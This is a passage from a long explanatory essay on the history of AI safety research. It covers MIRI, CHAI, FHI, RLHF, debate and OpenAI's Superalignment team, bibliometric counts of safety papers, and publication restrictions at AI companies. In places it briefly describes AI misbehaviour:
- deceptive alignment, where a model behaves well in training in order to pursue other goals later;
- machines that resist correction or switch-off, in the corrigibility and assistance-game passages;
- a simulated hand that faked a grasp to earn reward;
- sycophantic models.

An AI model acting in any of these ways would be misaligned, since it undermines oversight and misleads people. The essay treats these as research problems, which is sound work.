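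From 2017 MIRI put most of its effort into a second, more engineering-heavy programme. Nate Soares, then its director, wrote in December 2020 that this programme had "largely failed". His verdict did not cover agent foundations, which continued on a smaller scale. In 2023 MIRI prioritised policy and communications because it expected alignment research to be too slow and had found politicians and the public more receptive than it had expected. One staff member dissented in the announcement, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best.

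The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained in its newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. MIRI considered keeping the group under its legal umbrella with separate funding, but decided against it. Abram Demski, a researcher on the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for over a month and had not yet found a grant.

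MIRI has remained solvent. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023 and expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserves, according to its end-of-year update (MIRI, 2024). In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That winter's fundraiser raised $3.4 million of its $6 million target. Then Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune also supports Coefficient Giving, gave $10 million, and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the organization's reserves have roughly tripled.

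Other safety researchers had doubts about this style of work. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 expert interviews from 2023 and early 2024, lists excessive reliance on theoretical argument among the mistakes interviewees mentioned most often. Many interviewees criticised MIRI, though nobody from MIRI was available to reply.

Some of MIRI's questions have lasted better than its mathematics. In 2015 Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues wrote about "corrigibility", or whether an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off. In 2019 Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and others described how a system might behave well in training only because it expected to pursue different goals later. Apollo looks for this kind of behaviour in real models with its tests for scheming, and Hubinger later moved to Anthropic to study it.

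### Berkeley's machine that doesn't know its goal

Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, wanted to solve the off-switch problem differently, by making machines uncertain about what people want. He thought it was dangerous to give a powerful machine a fixed goal, because people are bound to specify some goals wrongly. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy.

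The same year, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues formalized this idea as an assistance game. In the game, a person and a machine both score points according to the person's preferences. Only the person knows those preferences, so the machine has to infer them from what the person does.

Suppose a machine is considering an action that has a 60% chance of gaining a person 10 points and a 40% chance of losing them 10. If the machine acts, the expected gain is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 points. If it switches itself off, the gain is zero. If it proposes the action and lets the person decide whether to switch it off, the bad outcome never happens, and the expected gain is 6 points. The machine therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone.

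The machine has less reason to wait for a person's decision if people make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the machine does better by acting on its own once e exceeds 0.4. It also gains nothing by waiting if it is certain of the answer. In 2017 Ryan Carey showed that a machine with a faulty model of people could become confident of the wrong goal and then ignore attempts to correct it. Russell's approach thus moves much of the difficulty from specifying a goal to specifying how people's behaviour reveals their goals.

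Assistance games are also hard to compute, and for years researchers tried them only on small problems. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw, Russell and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told the plan, with more than 10^400 possible goals. It did better than assistants they trained by imitation or standard reinforcement learning. This is progress after nearly ten years, but no major company is known to train its main models this way.

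CHAI's researchers have spread more widely than its method. Anca Dragan, who worked on the original papers, went on to lead safety research at Google DeepMind. Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT, and Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI.

### Nineteen years at Oxford

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. Its first three years of funding came from James Martin, an entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million for research on the future. In its first years, FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Anders Sandberg, one of the three, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that they worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because they could get grants for it.

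The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) came to focus on AI almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about threats to humanity's existence, and the chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. FHI hired its first two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, when few academics took the subject seriously. At its peak, just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff.

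Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) £13.3 million in 2018, then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute. Much of it went unspent because the faculty had little capacity for new appointments and then, in 2020, froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. Many researchers left, and the FTX Future Fund, a promising new source of money, collapsed in 2022. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

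Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Staff jokingly defined a unit of work, the Oxford, as reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the donor and the university had approved it.

Oxford has said much less about the closure. In a statement to the journalist Tom Ough, it praised FHI's contribution and said the decision followed a regular review of how best to organise research. Bostrom told Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, that the university's stated reason was a lack of operational capacity to manage FHI. Oxford had suspended and investigated Bostrom after a racist email he wrote in 1996 came to light in January 2023, and concluded that he did not hold racist views. Bostrom says Oxford denied any link between the email and the closure. The freeze had begun more than two years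 before the email became public.

Some former staff partly blamed FHI itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Most of its offences were trivial, such as travelling without a risk assessment or forgetting to cancel a phone contract. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter criticising Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg admits that the institute neglected university politics.

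FHI and the faculty also disagreed about what counted as good work. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. The Global Priorities Institute, which studied similarly large questions in the same faculty but wrote more conventional papers, was still open when Ough wrote. This suggests the faculty could tolerate the subject more easily than FHI's way of working.

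By then much of FHI's work had left Oxford. Its largest team, which worked on AI governance, became an independent nonprofit in 2021 to escape the faculty's rules. AI companies hired other researchers, including Jan Leike, who had worked on technical safety at FHI in the mid-2010s.

### From a backflip to ChatGPT

Leike moved to DeepMind. In 2017 he, Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and three others published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the work behind what is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The paper was a joint project of Google-owned DeepMind and OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit.

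The researchers wanted to train machines to do things that people can recognise but can't easily define. Most people know a backflip when they see one, but few could write a formula that rewards a simulated robot for doing one. The researchers therefore showed a person two clips of the robot, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the answers. If it gives clip A a total reward of a and clip B a total of b, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is

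e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b)

With a = 2 and b = 1, this is about 73%. If people keep choosing B, training lowers a and raises b. Meanwhile the robot practises whatever earns the highest predicted reward, which produces new clips for people to compare. To save effort, the researchers trained several reward models and asked people mostly about clips for which the models' predictions differed.

The robot learned its backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour. On a set of standard simulated robotics tasks, a robot trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true score. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, with more mixed results. OpenAI also reported that a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

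OpenAI applied the method to language models in 2019 and used it in 2022 to train InstructGPT, with around 40 contractors writing and ranking answers. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. OpenAI used nearly the same procedure to train ChatGPT, released that November, and other companies trained their own chatbots similarly. Developers have since changed many details, often using AI systems to make some of the comparisons.

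People in the field disagree about whether RLHF was a victory for safety. In January 2023 Christiano defended it as a simple first step that researchers needed to take before they could study harder cases. He thought it had sped up AI development only slightly, since companies would have found another way to make their models useful. Critics replied that RLHF had helped turn an awkward text predictor into a product with mass appeal, which attracted investment and intensified competition. They also argued that it made models look safer without changing what they might do when nobody could check.

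Christiano is probably right that somebody else would have found a method like RLHF, because it is simple and has obvious commercial value. But that commercial value also weakens the case for calling RLHF a triumph of safety research, since a company with no interest in safety would have wanted it too. RLHF did make models much more likely to refuse dangerous requests, which is a real benefit.

RLHF still has the limit seen with the simulated hand, which is that it rewards what people approve of, and that isn't always what is true or good for them. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2023 that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering, which the company attributed partly to its use of thumbs-up ratings. The problem gets worse when a model's work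 is too difficult for people to assess.

### Letting the machines argue

*AI safety via debate*, written by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei at OpenAI in 2018, proposed a solution in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides who won. The researchers hypothesized that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. A judge who could never examine every argument on a subject might still follow a debate, because the debaters single out one point of disagreement at each stage.

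The researchers supported the idea with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory they need. A judge with limited time can directly check solutions only to problems in a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger. PSPACE includes working out who wins many board games when both sides play perfectly. The debaters take turns naming their best moves, and the judge has to look only at the final position.

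Irving's group also ran a small experiment with handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that received only six pixels of each image. It recognised 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when two debaters chose them to support opposing answers.

Debates between people were more discouraging. Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, and Christiano reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater could build a long argument containing an error that neither side could find. The honest debater might know the conclusion was false but not which step was wrong.

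Irving had meanwhile left for DeepMind, where the research continued. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used weaker language models to judge debates between stronger ones. Debate consistently worked better than having one model argue for a randomly assigned answer. But it clearly beat asking the judge directly only when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Irving then joined the UK's AI Security Institute, where he became chief scientist. In 2025 he and two colleagues published a new form of debate to address the hidden errors that Barnes and Christiano had found. They proved that it works under certain assumptions, but nobody has shown that it works for frontier models.

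### Ten months of Superalignment

OpenAI returned to the problem in July 2023 with a new team, Superalignment, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. OpenAI gave the team four years to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

The team's main paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, appeared that December. Nobody could yet test how people would supervise a superhuman model, so Collin Burns and colleagues had a weak model supervise a strong one. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, including the wrong ones, and measured how much of the gap between the two models this closed. For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, GPT-4 trained on correct answers scores 80%, and GPT-4 trained on the supervisor's answers scores 72%, the last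 model has closed 12 points of a 20-point gap, or 60%.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half of the gap, and nearly 80% when the training encouraged it to rely on its own answers. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the task that RLHF depends on. The team also acknowledged a weakness in the experiment. GPT-4 had learned from a great deal of human writing about these tasks, so it already had the knowledge that the training drew out. This may not be true of a task that no human can do.

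OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned, and moved its work into other research groups (Goldman, 2024). Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team's work said it never received the computing power OpenAI had promised (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Quartz, summarising these reports, adds that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down requests for the necessary chips. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's questions.

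The promise covered four years. If OpenAI had meant to provide the computing power at a steady rate, the team would have been due only about 4% of the July 2023 total in its first ten months, so a budget far below 20% does not prove that OpenAI was behind. But the company never published a schedule, and its repeated refusals are hard to reconcile with a serious attempt to keep the promise.

Leike joined Anthropic the same month to lead similar research, and several colleagues followed, including Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner. Sutskever founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence. Fortune (2024) lists eight researchers who had left OpenAI by August, including Burns, Kirchner and John Schulman. Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, had taken charge of its alignment work after Leike left, and he also went to Anthropic. Some of the team's research, including the large sparse autoencoder for GPT-4,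 appeared only after the team had dissolved.

### Setting, idea or events?

Superalignment depended on its parent company more than any of the others did. Only a company that trained frontier models could have promised so much computing power, and the same company could withhold it and close the team on its own. The board's attempt to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 also played a part. Sutskever had joined the attempt, and he largely disappeared from public view once Altman returned. The research itself had not failed, and within weeks Leike found a competitor willing to fund it.

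For FHI at Oxford, being in the philosophy faculty mattered more than being at a university. FHI and CHAI both had a prominent founder and large grants from the same donor. But CHAI's doctoral students were computer scientists in a computer science department, and they published at their field's usual conferences. FHI employed more non-philosophers than philosophers, on contracts of two or three years, and renewed only about 30% of those contracts.

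MIRI's case is the hardest to explain by its institutional setting. Rapid progress in language models convinced its leaders that they had too little time to develop a general theory, and anyone who shared their forecast might have made the same choice at a university or a company. The nonprofit setting did make the choice easier to carry out, because a few people could close the whole programme. At Berkeley, Russell has tenure and could keep working on assistance games for years after most of the field had turned to language models, but companies haven't adopted them. RLHF didn't need the protection of tenure, because by 2022 it had given OpenAI a product that people wanted to use.

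## What do counts of papers and citations show?

Adversarial robustness, interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities are famous cases, so they may not be typical. Counts of papers and citations cover far more research, including work that almost nobody remembers. They measure what researchers publish and what their colleagues notice, so they are better evidence of how steadily research continued and how widely it spread than of whether it was the right research to pursue.

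### Unusual references and unfashionable ideas

*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compares universities and companies across AI research as a whole. It covers papers from leading AI conferences between 1995 and 2020, and separates all-university teams from all-company and mixed ones. Among papers published in 2015, those from companies were about 74% more likely to be in the most-cited 10% five years later. University teams scored higher on novelty, with a median score 2.8 times that of company teams in 2020.

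The novelty score is based on the journals and conferences where a paper's references appeared. A list of 20 references contains 190 pairs of these venues. For each pair, Liang and colleagues compared how often the two venues appear in the same list with how often they would by chance. If a pair appears together 40 times, while chance would produce 100 appearances with a standard deviation of 20, its z-score is (40 − 100) ÷ 20, or −3, which makes it an unusual combination. A paper's novelty depends on the most unusual tenth of its pairs. In a list of 20, two references to a distant field create at least 36 unusual pairs, which can be enough to make a paper look novel.

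This measure is poor at identifying risky research on unfashionable subjects. In 2004, a paper on neural networks that cited the usual neural network journals would have looked conventional, although most of the field had lost interest in the subject. One of the highly novel papers in the study applied a type of neural network to chest X-rays. Few earlier papers had combined those literatures, but using neural networks in medicine was not a career risk at the time.

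Liang and colleagues found that the universities' lead in novelty persisted after they allowed for team size, seniority and subject. But in their full statistical model, the gap in novelty between robotics and language processing was more than twice the gap between universities and companies. Most company researchers trained at universities, so the comparison can't separate the effect of working somewhere from the kind of people who choose to work there.

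The companies' lead in citations is probably due in large part to the models they release, because researchers cite the models they use. In 2022, company teams introduced 25 of the notable models that the study examined, and university teams introduced two.

### Who comes first?

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Six American universities produced 795, and five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) produced 383. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were each cited far more for this work than any of the universities.

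For most of their analysis, Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors. Suppose a paper with 200 citations has two authors at OpenAI, one at Stanford and one at Oxford, which is not in the sample. OpenAI receives half a paper and 100 citations, Stanford receives a quarter of a paper and 50 citations, and Oxford's quarter is not counted. This method, known as fractional authorship, reduces the universities' total to 438 papers and the companies' to 255. The universities' total falls more, probably because their researchers more often write papers with people outside the 11 institutions. The method treats all authors equally, so a student who did most of the work gets the same share as a colleague who gave advice.

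The companies' citations were concentrated in alignment and testing, while the universities had much more influence on research into ethics and bias. In a keyword search, only 6% of the universities' papers on generative AI and 4% of the companies' dealt with risks that appear once people use a product, such as misinformation or errors in medical settings. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk, though a keyword search can't establish motives.

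Their sample has some large gaps. They searched for terms such as "language model" and "transformer", which miss most research on fooling image classifiers. An OpenAI model then sorted the papers based on their titles and abstracts. OpenAlex, their main database, contains nothing from Anthropic, so they collected its papers from the company's website. The sample also seems to lack the InstructGPT paper, which has about 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors. OpenAI's generative AI papers in the sample, including those not about safety, have fewer than 18,000 citations in total, so adding this one paper would raise the company's total by more than 70%.

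The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University counts much more broadly. ETO's *How we define AI safety* includes any research meant to ensure that AI systems do what they are supposed to "with minimal adverse side effects". ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the prominent topics. In the latest data, from ETO's *AI safety*, Carnegie Mellon leads with 646 articles between 2019 and 2024. Google is seventh, with 363, but its articles average about 200 citations each, compared with 90 for Carnegie Mellon's. The ten most prolific companies include Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and power tools, in eighth place, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

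ETO credits a whole article to every organisation with at least one author, according to its *Documentation*, so OpenAI, Stanford and Oxford would each get one for the paper in the earlier example. The rankings also change between editions. Google was first in ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covered 2018 to 2023, but is seventh in the newer edition. Five of those six years are also in the newer data, so the fall probably has little to do with Google's research. A likelier cause is the more accurate information about authors' employers that ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions.

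In 2026 another group used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences. It identified 2,328 safety papers from their titles and abstracts, then checked the full texts for links to a list of safety organisations and funders. If only the organisation that led the work gets credit, the MATS training programme comes first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, a research institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. If any affiliation counts, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51, because company researchers often advise or join projects that others lead. The rules for choosing a lead organisation also favoured MATS and Mila. A training programme could qualify through the acknowledgements alone, while a company qualified only if its own researchers led the paper.

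| What the count measures | Leading organisations |
|---|---|
| Citations of safety papers, 2020 to March 2025 (Strauss and colleagues) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Safety articles, 2018–2023 (ETO) | Google, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford |
| Safety articles, 2019–2024 (ETO) | Carnegie Mellon, Tsinghua, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Most-cited tenth of articles, 2019–2024 (ETO) | Tsinghua, Carnegie Mellon, Google |
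| Conference papers, 2019–2026, by lead organisation | MATS, Mila, Google DeepMind |
| Conference papers, 2019–2026, by any affiliation | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic |

Google, which owns Google DeepMind, appears in five of the six rows, and no other organisation appears in more than three. The choice of count can therefore determine whether universities or companies seem to lead safety research.

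### Growth from outside

The conference data are more useful for measuring how widely safety research has spread. Safety papers rose from 9 of the 2,701 accepted in 2019 (0.3%) to 999 of 11,979 in 2026 (8.3%), even though the 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS. Most of the growth came from researchers with no visible connection to the organisations and funders on the list. Five of the nine papers in 2019 had a visible connection, compared with 150 of the 954 papers in 2026 whose full text was available, so papers with a connection made up about 15% of the increase. The search missed perhaps a tenth of affiliations, which is too few to change this result.

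This is good evidence that safety research no longer depends on the groups that first promoted it. Some of the increase may come from labeling, though, since researchers who study robustness have more reason to mention safety in an abstract now than in 2019. The dedicated funders still matter to the papers they support, and Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, twelve times as many as the next philanthropic funder.

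Interpretability accounts for 28% of the safety papers, and in 2023 it overtook adversarial robustness as the largest topic. Only 55 papers concern dangerous-capability evaluations, although companies and governments now rely on such tests. The people who run them usually report the results elsewhere.

A genealogy of the field, also from 2026, lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as the founding of an organisation, a milestone paper or a grant (the grants total about $764 million). Each entry has a date, a source, the people or organisation involved, and one of 18 research directions. The compiler searched recent years much more thoroughly than early ones, so the number of events partly reflects how hard the compiler looked. The share of events concerning theoretical foundations and strategy fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, but the 67% is only six of nine events.

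The compiler therefore also counted papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, often before a journal or conference has accepted it. Three directions show different patterns:

- Interpretability is rising, from 69 papers in 2021 to 657 in 2025.
- RLHF rose from 25 papers to 1,777 over the same period. The genealogy classes it as absorbed, because it became a standard way to train commercial models.
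- Agent foundations, the mathematical work that MIRI championed, has faded. Events become rare after 2021, and the last is MIRI's change of course in 2024.

Keyword counts need careful reading because they depend on the search terms. The count of all safety papers, with each paper included only once, rose about elevenfold, from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025. Interpretability grew about 9.5-fold, so by these figures it roughly kept pace with the field. An earlier search had included the word "interpretability" on its own, and removing it cut the number of interpretability papers severalfold. Agent foundations barely registers before 2024, because the research is older than the widespread use of the term. The counts therefore make the direction appear to begin in the year its best-known sponsor gave it up.

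### Do the counts miss most of the universities' contribution?

Research can help with AI safety even if nobody involved thinks of it as safety research. An essay from around 2020 tried to estimate how much university work of this kind existed. It started with the number of academic computer scientists working on AI, between 84,000 and 103,000, and multiplied it by the share of their work that would help to control much more advanced systems:

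relevant share = (C × O × L) + (S × L)

C is the share of academic AI research that aims to make systems more capable, and O is the part of it that also makes current systems safer. S is the share that studies the safety of current systems directly. L is the part of all this safety work that would still be useful for far more powerful AI.

If C is 80%, O is 10%, S is 5% and L is 10%, the relevant share is 1.3%, so 90,000 academics do the equivalent of 1,170 people's work on the problem. The essay then cut the value of that work by 80% because these researchers aim at something else, which leaves the equivalent of 234 people. For comparison, its author knew of about 37 people who worked full-time on alignment and posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion. (*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* later put the number of full-time technical safety researchers at 620.)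 If L is 1%, the 234 falls to 23. Nobody has measured L, and the essay warned readers not to trust the averages.

Several safety researchers replied that the discount should be much larger. One guessed that dedicated safety researchers had done about 70% of the valuable work despite their small numbers. They argued that the hardest problems need people deliberately trying to solve them, and that a lot of work on one part of a problem can't make up for neglect of another. Formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a program meets a specification, is an example. Universities have studied it for decades, but nobody knows how to write a specification for "doesn't manipulate people".

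Spam research and probing did not begin as safety work, but they supplied methods that safety researchers later needed. Questions about what a very capable system might do against its developers' wishes, however, have come mostly from people who were already worried about that risk.

### Work that never becomes a paper

Counts of papers tend to overstate universities' share of AI safety research because they miss more of the work done elsewhere. University researchers usually publish what they finish, but companies and governments have reasons to keep some of their work private, and nonprofits often publish on their own websites.

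Strauss and colleagues leave out system cards, the reports that companies publish about new models. The Alignment Research Center's test of GPT-4 appeared in one, so their count would not include it. ETO acknowledges that it cannot know how much commercial and military research remains hidden. Counts can also miss published company work. A reader pointed out that the list compiled for *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, by the think tank IAPS, was missing some of Google DeepMind's interpretability papers.

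Counts of papers also miss forum posts. For *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched three academic databases for papers published up to 2019. The journal with the most technical safety papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, which few people working on alignment would have named as a place to follow their field. The three researchers noted that many interesting ideas appeared only in preprints, blog posts and the comments beneath them, and that MIRI had decided to keep most of its work private. Arb Research included blog posts in its *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, but acknowledged that the review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems". Early, speculative work often doesn't fit that description, because the people doing it are still working out what the problem is.

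Government work is even harder to count. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes papers, but a team can use Inspect, its testing toolkit, every day without citing it. A test that relies on classified information may influence a model's release without appearing in any database.

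## What does each setting reward, and what may its researchers publish?

Some research never becomes a paper because nobody had time to write it up. Other work stays private because someone with a say over publication objected. Researchers also drop some projects early because they expect an objection or see no reward in continuing. The people who make these decisions vary by setting.

| Setting | What earns promotion or renewed support | Who can stop a project | Who can stop a paper |
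|---|---|---|---|
| University | Papers in respected venues, citations, grants | Funders and, for students, supervisors | Reviewers, but only at their own journal or conference |
| Company | Better products, safer releases, a good reputation for the company | Managers and executives | Managers, lawyers, policy and communications staff |
| Nonprofit | Results that donors value, respect from other safety researchers | The organisation's leaders and its donors | The organisation's leaders, and companies that gave it confidential access |
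| Government institute | Usefulness to ministers and security agencies | Ministers and senior officials | Officials, and companies whose secrets the paper contains |

### Universities: free to choose, slow to be noticed

A professor rarely needs an employer's permission to publish. If one conference rejects a paper, the authors can submit it elsewhere or post it online the same day. When Euro S&P rejected Carlini and Wagner's paper on attacking neural networks, a better conference accepted it. Getting jobs, grants and tenure (a permanent post) is a more serious worry, because the committees that award them often count papers and citations, and unfamiliar work may bring few of either.

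Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, tested this on 661,643 research articles from 2001, across all fields. They looked for pairs of journals that an article cited together and that no earlier article since 1980 had combined. Each new pair received a score for how hard the combination was to make:

difficulty = 1 − cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two journals is high if other articles tend to cite them alongside the same third journals. Suppose that recent articles cited journal A together with three other journals 3, 0 and 5 times, and journal B with the same three 6, 2 and 3 times. The similarity is (3 × 6 + 0 × 2 + 5 × 3) ÷ (√34 × √49), or about 0.81, so the first article to cite A and B together scores 1 − 0.81, or 0.19, for that pair. If no third journal had been cited with both A and B, the article would score 1. An article's novelty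 is the sum of the scores for all its new pairs. Most articles (89%) had no new pairs, and Wang and colleagues called the top 1% in each subject "highly novel".

Over 15 years, a highly novel article had 57% higher odds of reaching the most-cited 1% in its subject than a comparable article with no new pairs. If the ordinary chance is 1%, a highly novel article's chance is about 1.6%, so the great majority still don't reach the top 1%. Highly novel articles were also more likely to be among the least-cited tenth.

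Highly novel articles gained recognition late, and mostly from other fields. They were less likely than other articles to be among the most cited in the first two years, and became more likely only in the fourth. Their odds of becoming highly cited in other fields were 95% higher, but in their own field they had no clear advantage even after 15 years. They also appeared in journals with an impact factor (a measure of recent citations per article) 17% lower than that of comparable articles.

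This timing hurts young researchers. A doctoral student who publishes an unusual paper in the third year and applies for jobs in the fifth has citations only from the period when such papers do worst. The hiring committee probably comes from the field slowest to cite them.

Wang and colleagues could see only published articles, so they couldn't tell whether editors rejected novel work or its authors sent it to less prestigious journals. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) obtained records of about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences, including the rejected ones, and measured how unusual each manuscript's combinations of references were. Most editors seem to prefer papers that add something novel to a conventional core. The journals accepted 32% of manuscripts on average, and the acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage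 points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth. Conventionality made a larger difference. Manuscripts whose typical combinations were the most familiar did 19.9 points better than those whose typical combinations were the least familiar, although the journal *Cell* preferred less conventional work.

Journals may therefore be less of an obstacle than funders. Teplitskiy and colleagues acknowledge that many studies of grant competitions find a preference for safe projects. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012) examined reviews of medical grant proposals at a leading American medical school. In the published version of the study, evaluators gave highly novel proposals systematically lower scores. Scientists can submit a rejected paper elsewhere, but they abandon between a third and a half of the projects for which they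 fail to get a grant.

None of these studies covers the conferences where machine learning researchers mostly publish, and none measures whether a subject is unpopular. The general evidence makes it plausible that universities discouraged early safety research, but it can't show how much.

University researchers also lose some of their freedom when they need a company's data. According to Strauss and colleagues, academic partnerships with AI companies usually come with tight limits on access and require the company's approval before publication.

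### Carlini's choice

Nicholas Carlini compared three of the four settings when he changed jobs in March 2025. He had joined Google Brain straight after his doctorate in 2018, and thought it by far the best place to do open research on the problems he considered most important. Google later merged Brain into DeepMind, and getting papers approved became considerably harder. *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) blames DeepMind's leadership and praises his colleagues and immediate managers. He had kept publishing only by pushing his papers through "regardless of what the rules say", though from outside he seemed to be publishing normally.

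Carlini believed that research on security flaws should be open by default, because nobody yet knows how to make AI systems secure and no organisation will work it out alone. He also wanted scientific papers to be free of publicity and legalistic hedging. He shared the details of his complaints only with his Google colleagues, so outsiders can't tell which papers DeepMind held up or why.

He spent several months deciding what to do next. He considered starting a nonprofit for security research and, briefly, applying for a university post. For the nonprofit, he had several interested funders and had worked out much of the logistics. He chose Anthropic, initially for a year, mainly because a researcher at a company that trains large models can influence their design before release. He also thought he was better at technical work than at advising other people, which professors and heads of nonprofits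 have to do. He could leave a company after two months without hurting anyone but himself, while a nonprofit or a university would have required a commitment of at least two or three years.

Carlini knew that moving from one company to another was an odd response to his complaint. He had spent more than 20 hours talking to people at Anthropic, from co-founders to junior researchers, and they consistently told him that the company kept its training methods and product designs secret but treated safety research as something to share. He admitted that he had received "some special treatment" and did not know whether anyone else could get the same assurances. He also advised readers never to trust a company completely.

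In 2026 Carlini and three colleagues at Anthropic and ETH Zurich published an argument that research on attacking language models may not be making meaningful progress. This is poor advertising for a company that sells a language model, so the assurances appear to have meant something. But Carlini was famous in his field and had good alternatives. A new employee without that reputation or those options would find it much harder to make a company keep its promises.

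### Review at DeepMind and OpenAI

Other researchers have described similar restrictions at Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported stricter vetting there, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Most seriously, researchers alleged that DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse, or that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's (Sherwood News, *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*).

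DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to wider research. A six-month delay is irritating but does limited damage, since even a fast conference takes about three months to review a paper. Selective publication is worse, because outsiders would see only the comparisons that favored Google's models. DeepMind does publish some disappointing results. Its negative findings on sparse autoencoders came out less than a week before the Financial Times report, though they concerned a research method, not a product.

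Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff, suggests that the publication rules made DeepMind less attractive to researchers. According to Nolan, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in mid-2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. A quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic. But current and former staff also mentioned large cash offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public, so we can't tell from these figures how much the rules mattered.

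The best-documented case at OpenAI is that of Miles Brundage, who advised its leaders on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, published in October 2024, he wrote that so many people now reviewed OpenAI's publications from so many angles that he could no longer publish on all the topics he thought important. His account is credible because he gave his name, had helped write several versions of the company's policy, and still considered some restrictions reasonable. He also left because he wanted more time for research and more independence from the industry he studied. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI broke up his team and moved its members to other groups.

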